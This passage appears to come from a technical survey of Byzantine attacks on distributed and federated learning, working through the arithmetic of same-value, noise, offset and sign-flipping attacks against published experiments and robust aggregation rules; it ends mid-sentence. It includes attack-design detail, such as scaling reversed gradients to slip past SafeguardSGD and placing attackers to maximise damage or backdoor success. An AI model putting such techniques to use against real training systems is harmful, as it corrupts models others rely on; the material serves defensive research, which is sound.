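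One possible explanation is numerical overflow. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, the pixels of an average MNIST image add up to about 100. In the running example, one round raises every weight by 10 and so every score by about 1,000. Double-precision numbers cannot hold e¹⁰⁰⁰, so a program that computes the exponentials directly gets infinity divided by infinity, and the model becomes unusable. Most libraries avoid this by subtracting the largest score first. The server's drift would also break a program without this safeguard, by lowering the scores until all the exponentials round to zero. Overflow therefore explains the disagreement only if the 2018 program had the safeguard and the 2020 program did not, or if the server's step size was very small. The published results don't settle this.

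Linear regression has no such protection. It predicts x · v itself, so adding a constant to the weights changes every prediction. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2023) includes a small least-squares problem that makes the contrast easy to calculate. It has four agents, all linked to each other, and one is Byzantine. The model is a single number, which each honest agent fits to its own 10,000 random numbers with mean zero. The best model is therefore about 0, and the gradient at x is about x.

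Suppose the Byzantine agent always sends 100, all weights are 0.25, and the step size is 0.0008, as in the paper. Agents that exchange models settle where x = 0.75x + 25 − 0.0008x, which gives x ≈ 99.7. If the four agents instead sent gradients to a server, the model would settle where 0.75x + 25 = 0, which gives x ≈ −33.3. The sign differs because the server subtracts the message. Both arrangements fail, but the server's model ends up about a third as far from the correct value.

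Softmax regression is protected only against vectors that are identical for every digit. An attacker could send 100 for the 784 weights of the digit 0 and zero everywhere else. This takes no more knowledge than the original attack, and under model exchange it would make the victims label nearly every image a 0. Against a server, the attacker would have to send −100 instead, for the same reason as before. Neural networks with several layers lack even the limited protection, because adding a constant to the earlier layers changes the output. Plain gradient averaging therefore survived the 2018 experiment only because that message happens to be harmless to that kind of model, which is no reason to trust averaging.

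### A gap of 22,783 at 82 per cent accuracy

Hu and colleagues ran a harsher version, with 20 Byzantine agents against 40 honest ones and c = 1,000. Their own two methods did best. The other eight methods had these results after 150 epochs:

| Method | Accuracy | Optimality gap | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIDS | 0.098 | 65,336 | 0.042 |
| PMGT-SAGA | 0.8162 | 22,783 | 1.12 million |
| PMGT-LSVRG | 0.8227 | 22,783 | 1.12 million |
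| Prox-BRIDGE-K | 0.8649 | 1,634 | 191 million |
| Prox-Peng | 0.8915 | 0.196 | 0.61 |
| Prox-BRIDGE-M | 0.8942 | 0.167 | 0.0017 |
| Prox-BRIDGE-T | 0.8972 | 0.165 | 0.0020 |
| Prox-GeoMed | 0.9006 | 0.153 | 0.0027 |

The first three methods have no defence, and all have very large gaps, but two of them still classify more than 80% of images correctly. Shift invariance may explain this, because the gap includes the penalty on large weights, and that penalty can be enormous even when the model classifies every image correctly.

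The NIDS figure allows a check. Hu and colleagues add ‖x‖²/(2N) to the loss, where N is the 60,000 training images. A model with 1,000 in each of its 7,840 coordinates would pay

7,840 × 1,000² / 120,000 = 65,333

If it also gave all ten digits equal probability, its loss on the images would be about 2 above the best possible, as under the zero-sum attack. The sum is 65,335, and the reported gap is 65,336. The NIDS agents therefore almost certainly hold the attackers' vector, though this is an inference because Hu and colleagues do not publish the weights. Their objective also has a second penalty, the sum of the absolute weights divided by N, which would add another 131, but the published gaps appear to leave it out.

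The accuracy of 0.098 again matches that of a program that answers 0 because all ten scores are equal. By the derivation above, a little of the learned part should have survived and broken the tie. Rounding may have removed it, because single-precision numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart and a smaller difference between two digits' weights disappears.

By the same calculation, a gap of 22,783 corresponds to weights of about 590. The PMGT agents seem to have moved more than halfway to the constant while keeping enough of the learned part to rank the digits. Their consensus error is consistent with this. If it is an average squared distance, 1.12 million over 7,840 weights is a squared distance of 143 per weight, or a typical difference of 12. Random differences of that size would ruin a linear classifier, but if each agent has drifted to a different multiple of **1**, the differences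 don't affect its answers. The PMGT results are the best evidence that the same-value attack need not destroy a softmax classifier even when agents exchange models, but they come from methods that average several times per step and may not apply to DPSGD.

Prox-BRIDGE-K has the strangest row, with good accuracy, a gap of 1,634 and by far the largest consensus error. Hu and colleagues explain the disagreement by its rule of keeping a single received model, which can differ greatly from what the other agents hold. The numbers point to something more specific. One fortieth of 65,333 is 1,633. If exactly one of the 40 honest agents had picked the attackers' vector and the other 39 had good models, the average gap would be just over 1,633, and the average squared distance from the mean would be

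7,840 × 1,000² × (1/40) × (39/40) = 191 million

Both figures match the table. It seems 39 agents were fine at the end of the run and one held a vector with values in the thousands. Averaging over agents hides this kind of failure, and checking the accuracy of one randomly chosen agent misses it 39 times out of 40.

### Random noise in place of a constant

In a Gaussian attack, the Byzantine agents send random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The attacker can make these numbers as large as it likes, as in a same-value attack, but the noise has no fixed direction.

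When attackers send independent random noise, it partly cancels in the victim's average. If B attackers with equal weights have a total weight of β at the victim, and each draws noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in the average has standard deviation βσ/√B. With β = 0.1 and σ = 100, one attacker adds noise with standard deviation 10 to each model parameter, while four attackers with the same total weight add noise with standard deviation 5. A constant of 100 adds 10 to each parameter in both cases. Attackers who work together can avoid the cancellation by all sending the same random vector.

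Second, noise shifts each digit's score by a different amount, so softmax regression does not cancel it. Noise of 5 in each weight changes the score of an average image by about 47, up for some digits and down for others. In a trained classifier, the scores of competing digits usually differ by much less than that. The constant raises every score by the same amount, about 1,000, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

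Li and colleagues tested same-value and Gaussian noise attacks on the same server. With either four or eight Byzantine workers, gradient averaging withstood the same-value attack but failed under Gaussian noise. The noise attack was much stronger, though, because they set its standard deviation to 10,000. With four attackers, this added noise of about 1,000 per coordinate to the average gradient, whereas the same-value attack shifted each coordinate by only 20. Still, an honest gradient has coordinates of at most 1 before the penalty, so much weaker noise would probably have been enough to make averaging fail.

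In 2023, Peng and colleagues ran experiments with 100 agents, 20 of them Byzantine, and linked each pair with probability 0.5. The agents exchanged models, and the noise had a standard deviation of 100. DPSGD failed on both MNIST (images of digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing in the same format).

Both of these attacks use noise around zero, which requires no knowledge. When agents exchange models, such noise also shrinks the learned part by a factor of 1 − β per round, since the average message is zero. Hu and colleagues instead centre the noise on the weighted mean of the victim's honest neighbours. The attacker has to know their models, and the noise no longer erodes what the agents have learned. All the damage comes from the noise itself, with a standard deviation of 30. They used 32 honest and eight Byzantine agents. The first section quoted three of the ten results, and this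 is the full set:

| Method | Accuracy | Optimality gap | Consensus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIDS | 0.0742 | infinite | 30,396 |
| PMGT-LSVRG | 0.4985 | 42.7 | 32,041 |
| PMGT-SAGA | 0.5765 | 37.0 | 31,770 |
| Prox-BRIDGE-K | 0.8522 | 0.241 | 0.0020 |
| Prox-Peng | 0.8856 | 0.145 | 0.084 |
| Prox-BRIDGE-M | 0.8952 | 0.149 | 0.0011 |
| Prox-BRIDGE-T | 0.9001 | 0.121 | 0.0019 |
| Prox-GeoMed | 0.9002 | 0.115 | 0.0017 |
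| Prox-DBRO-LSVRG | 0.9165 | 0.032 | 0.0012 |
| Prox-DBRO-SAGA | 0.9197 | 0.006 | 0.000005 |

The two PMGT methods are less accurate here than under the constant, although their gaps are hundreds of times smaller. A consensus error of 32,000 means that the agents typically differ by about 2 in each weight. Under the constant they differed by 12 but were right far more often, as one would expect if the differences lay along **1** under that attack but not under this one.

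The gap of about 40 also has a different origin from the gap of 22,783, which consists almost entirely of penalty. Random weights of size 2 add only about 0.3 in penalty, but they spread the ten scores of an average image by about 19, which is enough to produce losses in the tens. The gap of about 40 therefore probably comes almost entirely from confident wrong answers. The gap for NIDS is probably infinite because the model gave the correct digit for at least one image a probability so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

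### Fixed offsets and the attacker's place in the network

A related attack adds a constant vector to the true model instead of replacing it. The Byzantine agent trains as it should, then sends

z = x + o

with the same offset o in every round. It has to do the training, but in return the learned part does not shrink, and the message stays near the honest models if the offset is small.

The push also has no upper limit, because the attacker's own true model rises along with its neighbours' and each message therefore starts from a higher point. In the running example, with an offset of 100 and the gradient left out, the models have risen by 10, 20 and 30 after one, two and three rounds, compared with 10, 19 and 27.1 under the constant.

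Only training can stop the rise. Emiola, Njilla and Enyioha (2021), in *On Distributed Optimization in the Presence of Malicious Agents*, analyse attackers that perturb their models in this way before broadcasting them. They find that the agents still converge to within some distance of the best model, and that this distance depends on the size of the perturbation. It can be very large. In the four-agent regression problem, an offset of 100 drives the models to 25/0.0008 = 31,250, whereas a constant message of 100 drives them to 99.7.

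Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, used fixed offsets to study which agents an attacker should take over. They chose this simple attack to keep the question of where the attackers sit separate from the question of what they send. Let W be the matrix of mixing weights. The entry of Wᵗ for agents i and k is the weight with which a message from k reaches i after t rounds, added up over all routes. Summing these entries over all rounds and all attackers, then averaging over the honest agents, gives the score of a set of attackers:

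score = (1/H) Σᵢ Σₖ (W + W² + … + Wᵀ)ᵢₖ

Here i runs over the H honest agents, k over the attackers, and T is the number of rounds. The score times the length of the offset predicts how far the attack moves the average honest model, again without the gradient. An attacker who knows the network can compute the score without training anything. Trying every possible set of attackers would take too long, so Gabrielli and Tolomei add attackers one at a time, each time choosing the agent that raises the score most. They then swap single agents as long as this helps.

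An attacker's position in the network affects how much weight other agents give its model. The weights given to any agent's model across the network, including by the agent itself, sum to 1, so a well-connected agent does not have more influence in total. But agents differ in how much of that 1 they keep for themselves. Gabrielli and Tolomei set the weight of each link to 1/(1 + d), where d is the larger number of links at its two ends. An agent with 19 links to less connected neighbours gives each of them 0.05 and keeps 0.05 for itself. An agent with two links, both to agents with 19 links, gives out 0.1 in total and keeps 0.9. Two attackers that are neighbours also give some of their weight to each other instead of to honest agents.

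The main experiments had 50 agents, five of them Byzantine, and ran for 30 rounds on six kinds of sparse network, with four to five links per agent on average. The agents trained a small neural network on MNIST. All attackers' offsets pointed in the same random direction, and each was 64 times as long as the attacker's own first model. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over five runs, for four ways of placing the attackers. MaxSpAN-FL is an earlier method that spreads the attackers far apart.

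| Network | Random | Most links | MaxSpAN-FL | Score with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 18.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Dragonfly (linked groups) | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Scale-free (a few large hubs) | 14.1 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| Communities of unequal agents | 16.1 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| Random geometric (near agents linked) | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 20.6 |

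Choosing the best-connected agents works well in networks with hubs but hardly better than random placement in networks without them. Spreading the attackers out shows roughly the opposite pattern. The score does well on every network, but on the ring and the dragonfly its lead over MaxSpAN-FL is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. The clearest gain over random placement is in the core-periphery network, where five attackers do about 60 per cent more damage.

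The losses are surprisingly moderate for such large offsets. Each agent trains on all its local data between exchanges, which probably repairs much of the damage.

Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested a robust rule, BALANCE, under which an agent accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to its own. They used 20 agents, four of them Byzantine, a much smaller offset of 2.5 times the first model's length, and 300 rounds. The loss of accuracy stayed limited when the attackers were placed as in the evaluation of BALANCE, but kept growing throughout training when they were placed using the score. Placement had an even larger effect on a backdoor attack, in which attackers train their models to label any image with a small white square as a 0. Better placement raised the backdoor's success rate from 39 to 99.8 per cent on a random network and from 16 to 82 per cent on a ring.

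Peng et al. and Hu et al. chose their Byzantine agents at random. This probably made little difference in the dense 2020 network, since most agents have similar positions. Placement has no effect when every agent averages with all the others. On a sparse network, a method that withstands randomly placed attackers may still fail when the attackers choose their positions.

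## Sign-flipping attacks: sending the true model reversed and enlarged

In a sign-flipping attack, a Byzantine agent works out the message that an honest agent would send in its place, multiplies it by a negative number and sends the result. If v is the true message, the false one is

z = −s v

where s is a positive number that sets how much the attacker enlarges the message. Li and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both used s = 4.

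A sign-flipping attacker needs training data and has to do the same work as an honest agent, which a same-value attacker can skip. Unlike a zero-sum attacker, it doesn't need to know anyone else's model and can send all its victims the same vector. The attack doesn't require malice, since one wrong sign in an agent's code can produce it with s = 1.

### What the attacker reverses

"Sign-flipping" refers to several different attacks, because honest workers usually send gradients when there is a server but send models in decentralised learning. Li and colleagues define the attack as reversing whatever a worker would have sent, so their attackers sent −4 times a model to RSA and −4 times a gradient to every other method. Their curves therefore compare RSA with the other methods under different attacks.

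The factor s also varies. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) had attackers reverse their gradients without enlarging them, so s = 1. A false gradient is then exactly as long as the true one, so a check on size cannot detect it.

Hu and colleagues reverse a different vector. If victim i has H honest neighbours, each attacker sends it

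z = −s (xᵢ + Σⱼ xⱼ) / (H + 1)

where the sum runs over those neighbours. The attacker reverses the plain mean of the honest models that the victim averages, including the victim's own. That takes slightly more knowledge than the zero-sum attack, which leaves the victim's own model out, and each victim has to get a different message. In work on servers, reversing the mean of the honest messages usually goes by another name, inner product manipulation. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) lists it separately from sign flipping, in which each attacker reverses only its own message.

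### How the average scales

Suppose that the honest agents all have the same true message v, and that the attackers' true message is also v. With a Byzantine weight of β, the average is

(1 − β) v + β (−s v) = (1 − β(1 + s)) v

The victim gets the true message multiplied by r = 1 − β(1 + s). The 1 in the brackets is the honest contribution that the attackers withhold, and s is what they also subtract. In the running example with ten equal weights and honest models of 1, an attacker with s = 4 sends −4, so the average is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

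The effect of r depends on what the agents exchange. Averaging gradients rescales one step by r, while averaging models multiplies everything learned so far by r in every round. For s = 4, and leaving out the gradient step in the last column:

| β | r | Averaging gradients | Averaging models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | learns at half speed | models halve every round |
| 0.2 | 0 | stops learning | models vanish in one round |
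| 0.3 | −0.5 | climbs the loss at half speed | models halve and change sign |
| 0.4 | −1 | climbs the loss at full speed | models change sign every round |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | climbs the loss at 1.5 times full speed | models grow by half and change sign |

The average is zero at β = 1/(1 + s) and the exact opposite of the true message at β = 2/(1 + s). For s = 10, these thresholds are about 0.09 and 0.18. For s = 1, they are 0.5 and 1, so attackers with less than half the weight cannot reverse the average. But attackers can choose a larger s. With a weight of 0.1, they can cancel the average with s = 9 and fully reverse it with s = 19.

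The formula is approximate when each attacker reverses its own message, because honest messages differ. In Hu and colleagues' version, the attackers reverse the mean that the victim is trying to compute, so the formula is exact if the victim weights all models equally.

### Reversed gradients: the 2018 server experiment

When a server averages gradients, the update under attack is

new x = x − γ r g

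When r is between 0 and 1, this is ordinary training with a smaller step size. When r is 0, training stops, and when r is negative, every step increases the loss.

Li and colleagues used 20 workers and s = 4, which happens to put their two tests exactly on the two thresholds. With four attackers, the 16 honest gradients sum to 16g in expectation and the four false ones to −16g, so the attackers produce a zero-sum attack in expectation without knowing any other worker's gradient.

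The cancellation holds only on average, because each worker draws its own 32 images. If the noise in one worker's gradient has variance τ² in some coordinate, the noise in the average has variance

(16 × τ² + 4 × 16 τ²) / 400 = 0.2 τ²

which is four times the 0.05τ² of 20 honest workers. So the server keeps moving, in random steps about twice as large as the usual noise. Nothing pulls it towards a lower loss on the images, and only the weak penalty on large weights pulls it towards zero.

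With eight attackers, the 12 honest gradients add up to 12g and the eight false ones to −32g. The total is −20g, the exact opposite of what 20 honest workers would send, so the model moves up the loss as fast as it would normally move down. The penalty eventually limits this climb, because the server computes it and the attackers cannot reverse it. If pixels run from 0 to 1, no coordinate of a softmax gradient can exceed 1, so the penalty of 0.01x stops any weight from passing 100. A model trained in this direction learns to give the correct digit a low probability, so its accuracy should fall below the 0.1 expected from guessing.

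Li and colleagues report that ordinary gradient descent failed with four attackers and with eight, and call this unsurprising. The arithmetic here is not part of their result, but it almost certainly explains why averaging failed. Averaging worked under the same-value attack, whose messages were at least 25 times as large in each coordinate, only because a constant shift does not affect softmax regression.

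The same calculation applies to a server that does not average. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) studies asynchronous training, in which the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives. One gradient reversed with s = 4 then undoes about four honest steps. Over many steps, β becomes the attackers' share of the messages rather than of the workers, so a single attacker could raise it by sending more often. The paper points out that the server may receive many Byzantine gradients in a row even when most workers are honest.

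### Why a factor of −1 still does damage

With s = 1, r is 1 − 2β, so reversed gradients from a minority should slow plain averaging but not stop it. If 40 per cent of the workers attack, r is 0.2, and the server should need about five times as many rounds, or a step size five times as large.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this case with four attackers among ten workers. They trained ResNet-20, a small neural network for image recognition, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each run lasted 140 passes through the data, and they kept the best of three initial step sizes. Plain averaging of the six honest workers alone reached an accuracy of 91.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 68.0 per cent on CIFAR-100. Under the attack, the accuracy of plain averaging fell to 81.4 and 38.3 per cent respectively.

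The same experiments include a second, largely unintended test of averaging. Allen-Zhu and colleagues propose a defence called SafeguardSGD, which removes suspicious workers and averages the gradients of the rest. To attack it, they multiplied gradients by only −0.6, a factor small enough to escape detection. The defence removed nobody, so it averaged all ten gradients.

| Gradients averaged | r | Honest images with the same noise | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
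|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six honest | 1 | 60 | 91.7 | 68.0 |
| Six honest, four times −0.6 | 0.36 | 17 | 89.3 | 60.0 |
| Six honest, four times −1 | 0.2 | 4 | 81.4 | 38.3 |

Accuracy falls as r falls, and the model keeps learning in all three cases, as the formula implies. But a loss of 30 percentage points on CIFAR-100 is more than "slower" suggests, partly because training had a fixed length. Noise probably accounts for much of the rest.

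Reversing a gradient reverses its useful part but leaves the variance of its noise unchanged. With s = 1, the average of ten gradients contains 0.2g and noise of variance τ²/10, the same variance as without an attack. A step size five times as large would restore the useful part, but it would also multiply the noise variance by 25, to 2.5τ², compared with τ² for one honest worker. Each worker uses ten images per round, so the rescaled average of ten workers under attack is as noisy as a gradient computed from four images.

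The third column of the table lists this number for each case. Over 70,000 rounds, four images per round is about six passes through the data, compared with 84 for the six honest workers. This measure is crude, since noisy training is not quite the same as short training, but it makes the lost accuracy much easier to understand.

Momentum cannot explain the result that Allen-Zhu and colleagues reported, because they trained without it. It is sometimes suspected in such cases because it adds part of the earlier updates to each new one, so false gradients keep affecting the model for many rounds. Unequal data are an unlikely cause too, because the researchers designed the method for workers whose gradients all have the same expected value.

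### Robust rules that do worse than the average

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tested several robust rules against the same attack with s = 1. Krum picks the gradient closest to its nearest neighbours. Its theory does not cover four attackers among ten workers, so they also ran it with three. Zeno tests each gradient on a small sample of images and drops those that reduce the loss least.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
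|---|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| Plain average | 81.4 | 38.3 |
| Krum, three attackers | 70.9 | 28.3 |
| Geometric median | 59.7 | 10.2 |
| Krum, four attackers | 57.0 | 10.9 |
| Zeno | 22.4 | 2.6 |
| Median of each coordinate | 22.0 | 2.1 |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues conclude that Krum and the geometric median are no better than the plain average, but the figures for both are a good deal worse. As implemented here, both rules return a single worker's gradient. When the noise is so large that a reversed gradient looks much like an honest one, the choice is close to random. A random choice picks an honest gradient six times out of ten, so the expected direction is 0.6g − 0.4g = 0.2g. The plain average has the same expected direction, but it also averages out the noise.

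Zeno failed for a related reason. It tested each gradient on ten images, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues consider too few to tell whether the sign is right. Sign flipping is probably not the main cause of the coordinate median's low accuracy, which stayed below 33 per cent on CIFAR-10 under every attack they tried, including ones that hardly affect an average.

SafeguardSGD does well because it adds up each worker's gradients over many rounds. The reversed part of the sum grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. The method caught all four attackers within 150 rounds.

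Larger factors cause a different kind of failure. Allen-Zhu and colleagues describe an attack on an older defence in which four of ten workers multiply their gradients by −5 for a few passes through the data and behave honestly the rest of the time. The defence does not detect them. Here r is −1.4, so the model climbs the loss faster than it normally descends. When the attack came in the first half of training, the weights overflowed within a single pass. Late in training, when the step size was a hundred times smaller, accuracy still fell to 11 per cent within two passes and never recovered beyond 40 per cent.

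### When a minority makes training diverge

A result in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the formula. The paper studies federated learning, in which a server sends its model to many clients, which train it on their own data and return their updates. In one test on synthetic data, 40 of 100 clients reversed their updates and enlarged them by a factor of 1.1. This gives r = 1 − 0.4 × 2.1 = 0.16, so learning with plain averaging should have been slow, but it diverged.

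In regression, noise can make the model's error grow under this attack. Both the gradient and its random part, the noise, grow with the error. Normally the pull towards the best model outweighs the noise. The attack leaves only 16 per cent of that pull and slightly increases the noise, so a step size that is safe in honest training can be too large.

Unequal data are another possible cause. The formula assumes that an attacker's true gradient equals everyone else's. Take a model with a single weight x, and suppose that the honest agents' data fit x = 1 best and the attackers' data fit x = −1. The honest gradient is then x − 1 and the attackers' true gradient x + 1. With 40 per cent attackers and s = 1, the average is

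0.6 (x − 1) − 0.4 (x + 1) = 0.2 x − 1

which is zero at x = 5. Training converges, but to a model far from the honest optimum, on the side away from the attackers' data. If the attackers' loss is also more than 1.5 times as steeply curved as the honest agents', the coefficient of x becomes negative and the model runs away. So with unequal data, even unenlarged gradients from a minority can ruin training.

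The same work tested a remedy: exchanging only a fifth of the model's coordinates in each round. This kept training stable, with an error close to that of two robust rules that exchange the whole model. The paper does not claim this as a general guarantee against sign flipping.

### Reversed models

When agents exchange models, the update under attack is

new x = r x − γ g

which has the same form as the zero-sum update, with r in place of the weight that the victim gives to its own model. If r lies between −1 and 1, the models settle at about

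x = −γ g / (1 − r)

For s = 4 and β = 0.1, that is two gradient steps from zero. At β = 0.2 it is one step, because each victim's model restarts from zero every round.

The attack therefore acts like an extra weight penalty of strength β(1 + s)/γ. In the running example with a step size of 0.01, the strength is 50, compared with 90 for the zero-sum attack and 10 for the same-value attack. The victims also keep learning from one another, because their neighbours' models shrink but do not cancel out. This would matter most if each agent had images of only one digit.

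At β = 0.4, r is −1, and the order of the two steps in a round determines whether the model's swings grow or fade. In the original DPSGD, an agent computes its gradient before averaging flips the model to the other side of zero, but subtracts it after the flip. This pushes the model further from zero, and the swings slowly grow. If agents take the gradient step first, it shrinks the model before the flip, and the swings slowly fade.

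Above 0.4, the order makes little difference. At β = 0.5, a model weight of 1 reaches about 58 after ten rounds and exceeds the largest single-precision number after about 220. The changing sign also makes accuracy confusing to interpret. Reversing all the weights of a softmax model reverses its ranking of the ten digits, so the digit it had ranked least likely gets the highest score. If the attack hit well-trained agents, their accuracy could alternate between good and almost zero from one round to the next, at least at first, and tests run only in even-numbered rounds might miss the attack.

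All this assumes that the attackers' own true models shrink along with everyone else's, which happens if the attackers follow the protocol and average what their neighbours send. But an attacker could ignore its neighbours, train a good model y by itself and keep sending −4y. This is the fixed-vector attack from the previous section, and with β = 0.1 the victims end up about ten gradient steps from −4y. They then have a large model that ranks the digits backwards, instead of a tiny one that still ranks them sensibly. An attacker loses nothing by isolating itself, so the version that follows the protocol is the weaker attack when β is small.

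### The decentralised tests of 2020 and 2023

In Peng and colleagues' network of 30 agents, three attackers each sent −4 times their own true model. With equal weights and 18 honest neighbours, a victim's average is 0.75 of the true model with one attacker among its neighbours, 0.52 with two and 0.32 with three. So the attack should roughly halve the models every round, and should have cancelled or reversed hardly any agent's average.

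They report results similar to those under the same-value attack, where DPSGD failed. Their sign-penalty method led the two trimmed-mean methods in accuracy by a wider margin, although its agents agreed slightly less. They attribute the weaker agreement to the small penalty parameter they chose for this test.

The derivation explains why DPSGD does badly, but not necessarily why it fails. A softmax model that is merely small can still classify most images correctly, as the two PMGT methods did under the zero-sum attack. Numerical overflow, a possible cause of failure under the same-value attack, is unlikely here because the models shrink. A collapse would be easier to explain if the simulated attackers' own models did not shrink with the victims' models, as in the case of the isolated attacker. The optimality gap, which Peng and colleagues did not measure, would help distinguish a small model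 from a reversed one.

The 2023 test by Hu and colleagues instead measured how much harm each additional attacker does. They used 100 agents and increased the share that were Byzantine, testing only their own two methods. Each attacker sent its victims −s times the mean of the victim's honest neighbourhood. Accuracy, optimality gap and consensus error all got worse as the share grew. This agrees with their theory, in which the bound on the remaining error contains a term that grows with the square of the ratio of Byzantine to honest agents.

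Some of the decline may be due simply to the honest agents having less training data. These experiments divide the 60,000 training images equally among all agents, including the Byzantine ones. With 40 attackers among 100 agents, the honest agents have 36,000 images between them, so they would learn slightly less even if the attackers sent nothing. This effect is probably small for a linear classifier on this data.

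Plain averaging would decline more abruptly. In a dense network with equal weights, β is close to the attackers' share of the network. With s = 4, the models would therefore shrink faster as that share rose to about 20 per cent, alternate in sign above it, and grow without limit from around 40 per cent. The methods of Hu and colleagues limit the effect of any single message, whatever its magnitude, so their performance should depend mostly on the number of attackers and little on s.

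### The attack in work of 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use the mildest version. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) multiplies the faulty clients' gradients by −1 and describes the attack as widely used in simulations. It traces the idea to signSGD, a training method that sends only the sign of each gradient coordinate, but the attack leaves each coordinate's magnitude unchanged. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* also uses a factor of −1 and credits the attack to Allen-Zhu and colleagues. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses the same factor, calls the attack "bit/sign flipping", and includes a small language model in its tests.

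The last of these also includes a "mimic" attack, in which the attackers behave honestly for 50 rounds and then send −2 times the average honest gradient. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, this would be sign flipping with s = 2, which makes the average zero when a third of the workers are attackers. Elsewhere, "mimic" usually means copying an honest worker.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) separates two attacks that other papers treat as one. In SignFlip, the attacker flips the signs of its local gradient updates, and in UpdateFlip, it reverses its whole model update just before sending it. Reversing a vector is the same as flipping all its signs, so the attacks must differ in when the attacker does it. A federated client often takes many training steps between messages. If it flips every gradient along the way, it trains to increase the loss and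 computes each new gradient at a worse model, where gradients are often larger. If it trains honestly and reverses only the total, it sends the negative of an honest update.

*Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) uses sign flipping in its experiments and calls it "state-of-the-art". That description is generous for a factor of −1, because plain averaging still moves downhill on average as long as the attackers are a minority with the same kind of data as everyone else. Beating plain averaging is therefore a better test of a robust rule than continuing to learn, and most of the robust rules in the 2020 experiments failed it.

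All six of these recent works concern systems with a server, not decentralised learners.

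## Rules that stop the three attacks, and attacks designed against those rules

Weighted averaging fails because a message moves the victim's model in proportion to the distance between the two. The methods that withstood the three attacks remove this proportionality. A trimmed mean drops extreme values, the sign-penalty method uses only the direction of the difference between the message and the model, and clipping shortens large differences.

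### One false message under three rules

An agent that uses a trimmed mean needs an upper limit, b, on the number of its Byzantine neighbours. In each coordinate, it drops the b largest and b smallest values and averages the rest. If a false value survives, the agent has dropped b larger values, and at most b − 1 of those came from other attackers, so at least one honest value was larger. By the same argument, at least one honest value was smaller. The result therefore stays within the range of the honest values in each coordinate, whatever the attackers send.

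The sign-penalty method of Peng and colleagues does not average at all. Each agent takes a gradient step and moves a small fixed distance towards each neighbour:

new xᵢ = xᵢ − γ (gᵢ + λ Σⱼ sign(xᵢ − xⱼ))

The sign function works on each coordinate separately. It returns 1 or −1 where the two models differ, and any value from −1 to 1 where they are equal (the calculations below use 0). The penalty parameter λ sets the strength of each neighbour's pull, which is the same whether the neighbour's value differs slightly or by a million.

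He and colleagues call their clipping rule ClippedGossip:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ)

If a difference is longer than the radius τ, "clip" shortens it to τ without changing its direction. A neighbour with weight w can therefore move the victim by at most wτ.

The table repeats the running example, with ten equal weights, nine honest models equal to 1 and one false message. It leaves out the gradient. The sign-penalty column uses λ = 0.005 and γ = 0.3, the values Peng and colleagues used at the start of training without attackers. The clipping radius of 0.5 is arbitrary.

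| Message | Plain average | Trimmed mean (b = 1) | Sign penalty | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 (zero-sum) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.95 |
| 100 (same-value) | 10.9 | 1 | 1.0015 | 1.05 |
| −4 (sign-flipping) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9985 | 0.95 |

Replacing 100 with a million would change only the plain average. The rules differ more clearly when the false message is small. A message of 1.5 moves the plain average to 1.05, and the clipped average moves to the same value because the message lies within the clipping radius. The trimmed mean is still 1, and the sign-penalty method gives 1.0015.

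### What the protection costs

The trimmed mean does so well in the table because the honest models are identical. If they were instead 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, with the victim's at 1, their mean would still be 1. But if the attacker sent −8, the victim would drop both −8 and the honest value 1.4, and the remaining eight values would average 0.95.

An honest value at the edge may carry information that the agent can't get elsewhere. He and colleagues tested this without attackers on a dumbbell-shaped network: two fully linked groups joined by a single link. One group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. Agents in the first group got stuck at 50 per cent accuracy with a trimmed mean, with the geometric median, and with Mozi, which keeps nearby models that do well on the agent's own data. All three rules treated the only model from the other group as an outlier. ClippedGossip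 did about as well as plain averaging, because it shortens an outlier's difference and still uses it. With a second link between the groups, the other three rules got past 50 per cent only when agents also averaged the incoming models in small random batches before applying the rule. Attackers who copy an honest model can exploit the same weakness of trimming, as the next section describes.

The clipping radius is hard to choose. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, note that no fixed radius can meet their definition of robustness. In the running example, the honest agents already agree, but a radius of 0.5 still lets one attacker move them by 0.05, so the radius has to shrink as the honest models converge. In the proof by He and colleagues, the radius depends on the distances between honest models, which an agent cannot compute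 without knowing who is honest. Their experiments use a practical substitute, but Gaucher and colleagues point out that no proof supports it.

For the sign penalty, Peng and colleagues proved an explicit bound. It requires a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards in every direction by at least some amount u. After many rounds, the expected error satisfies

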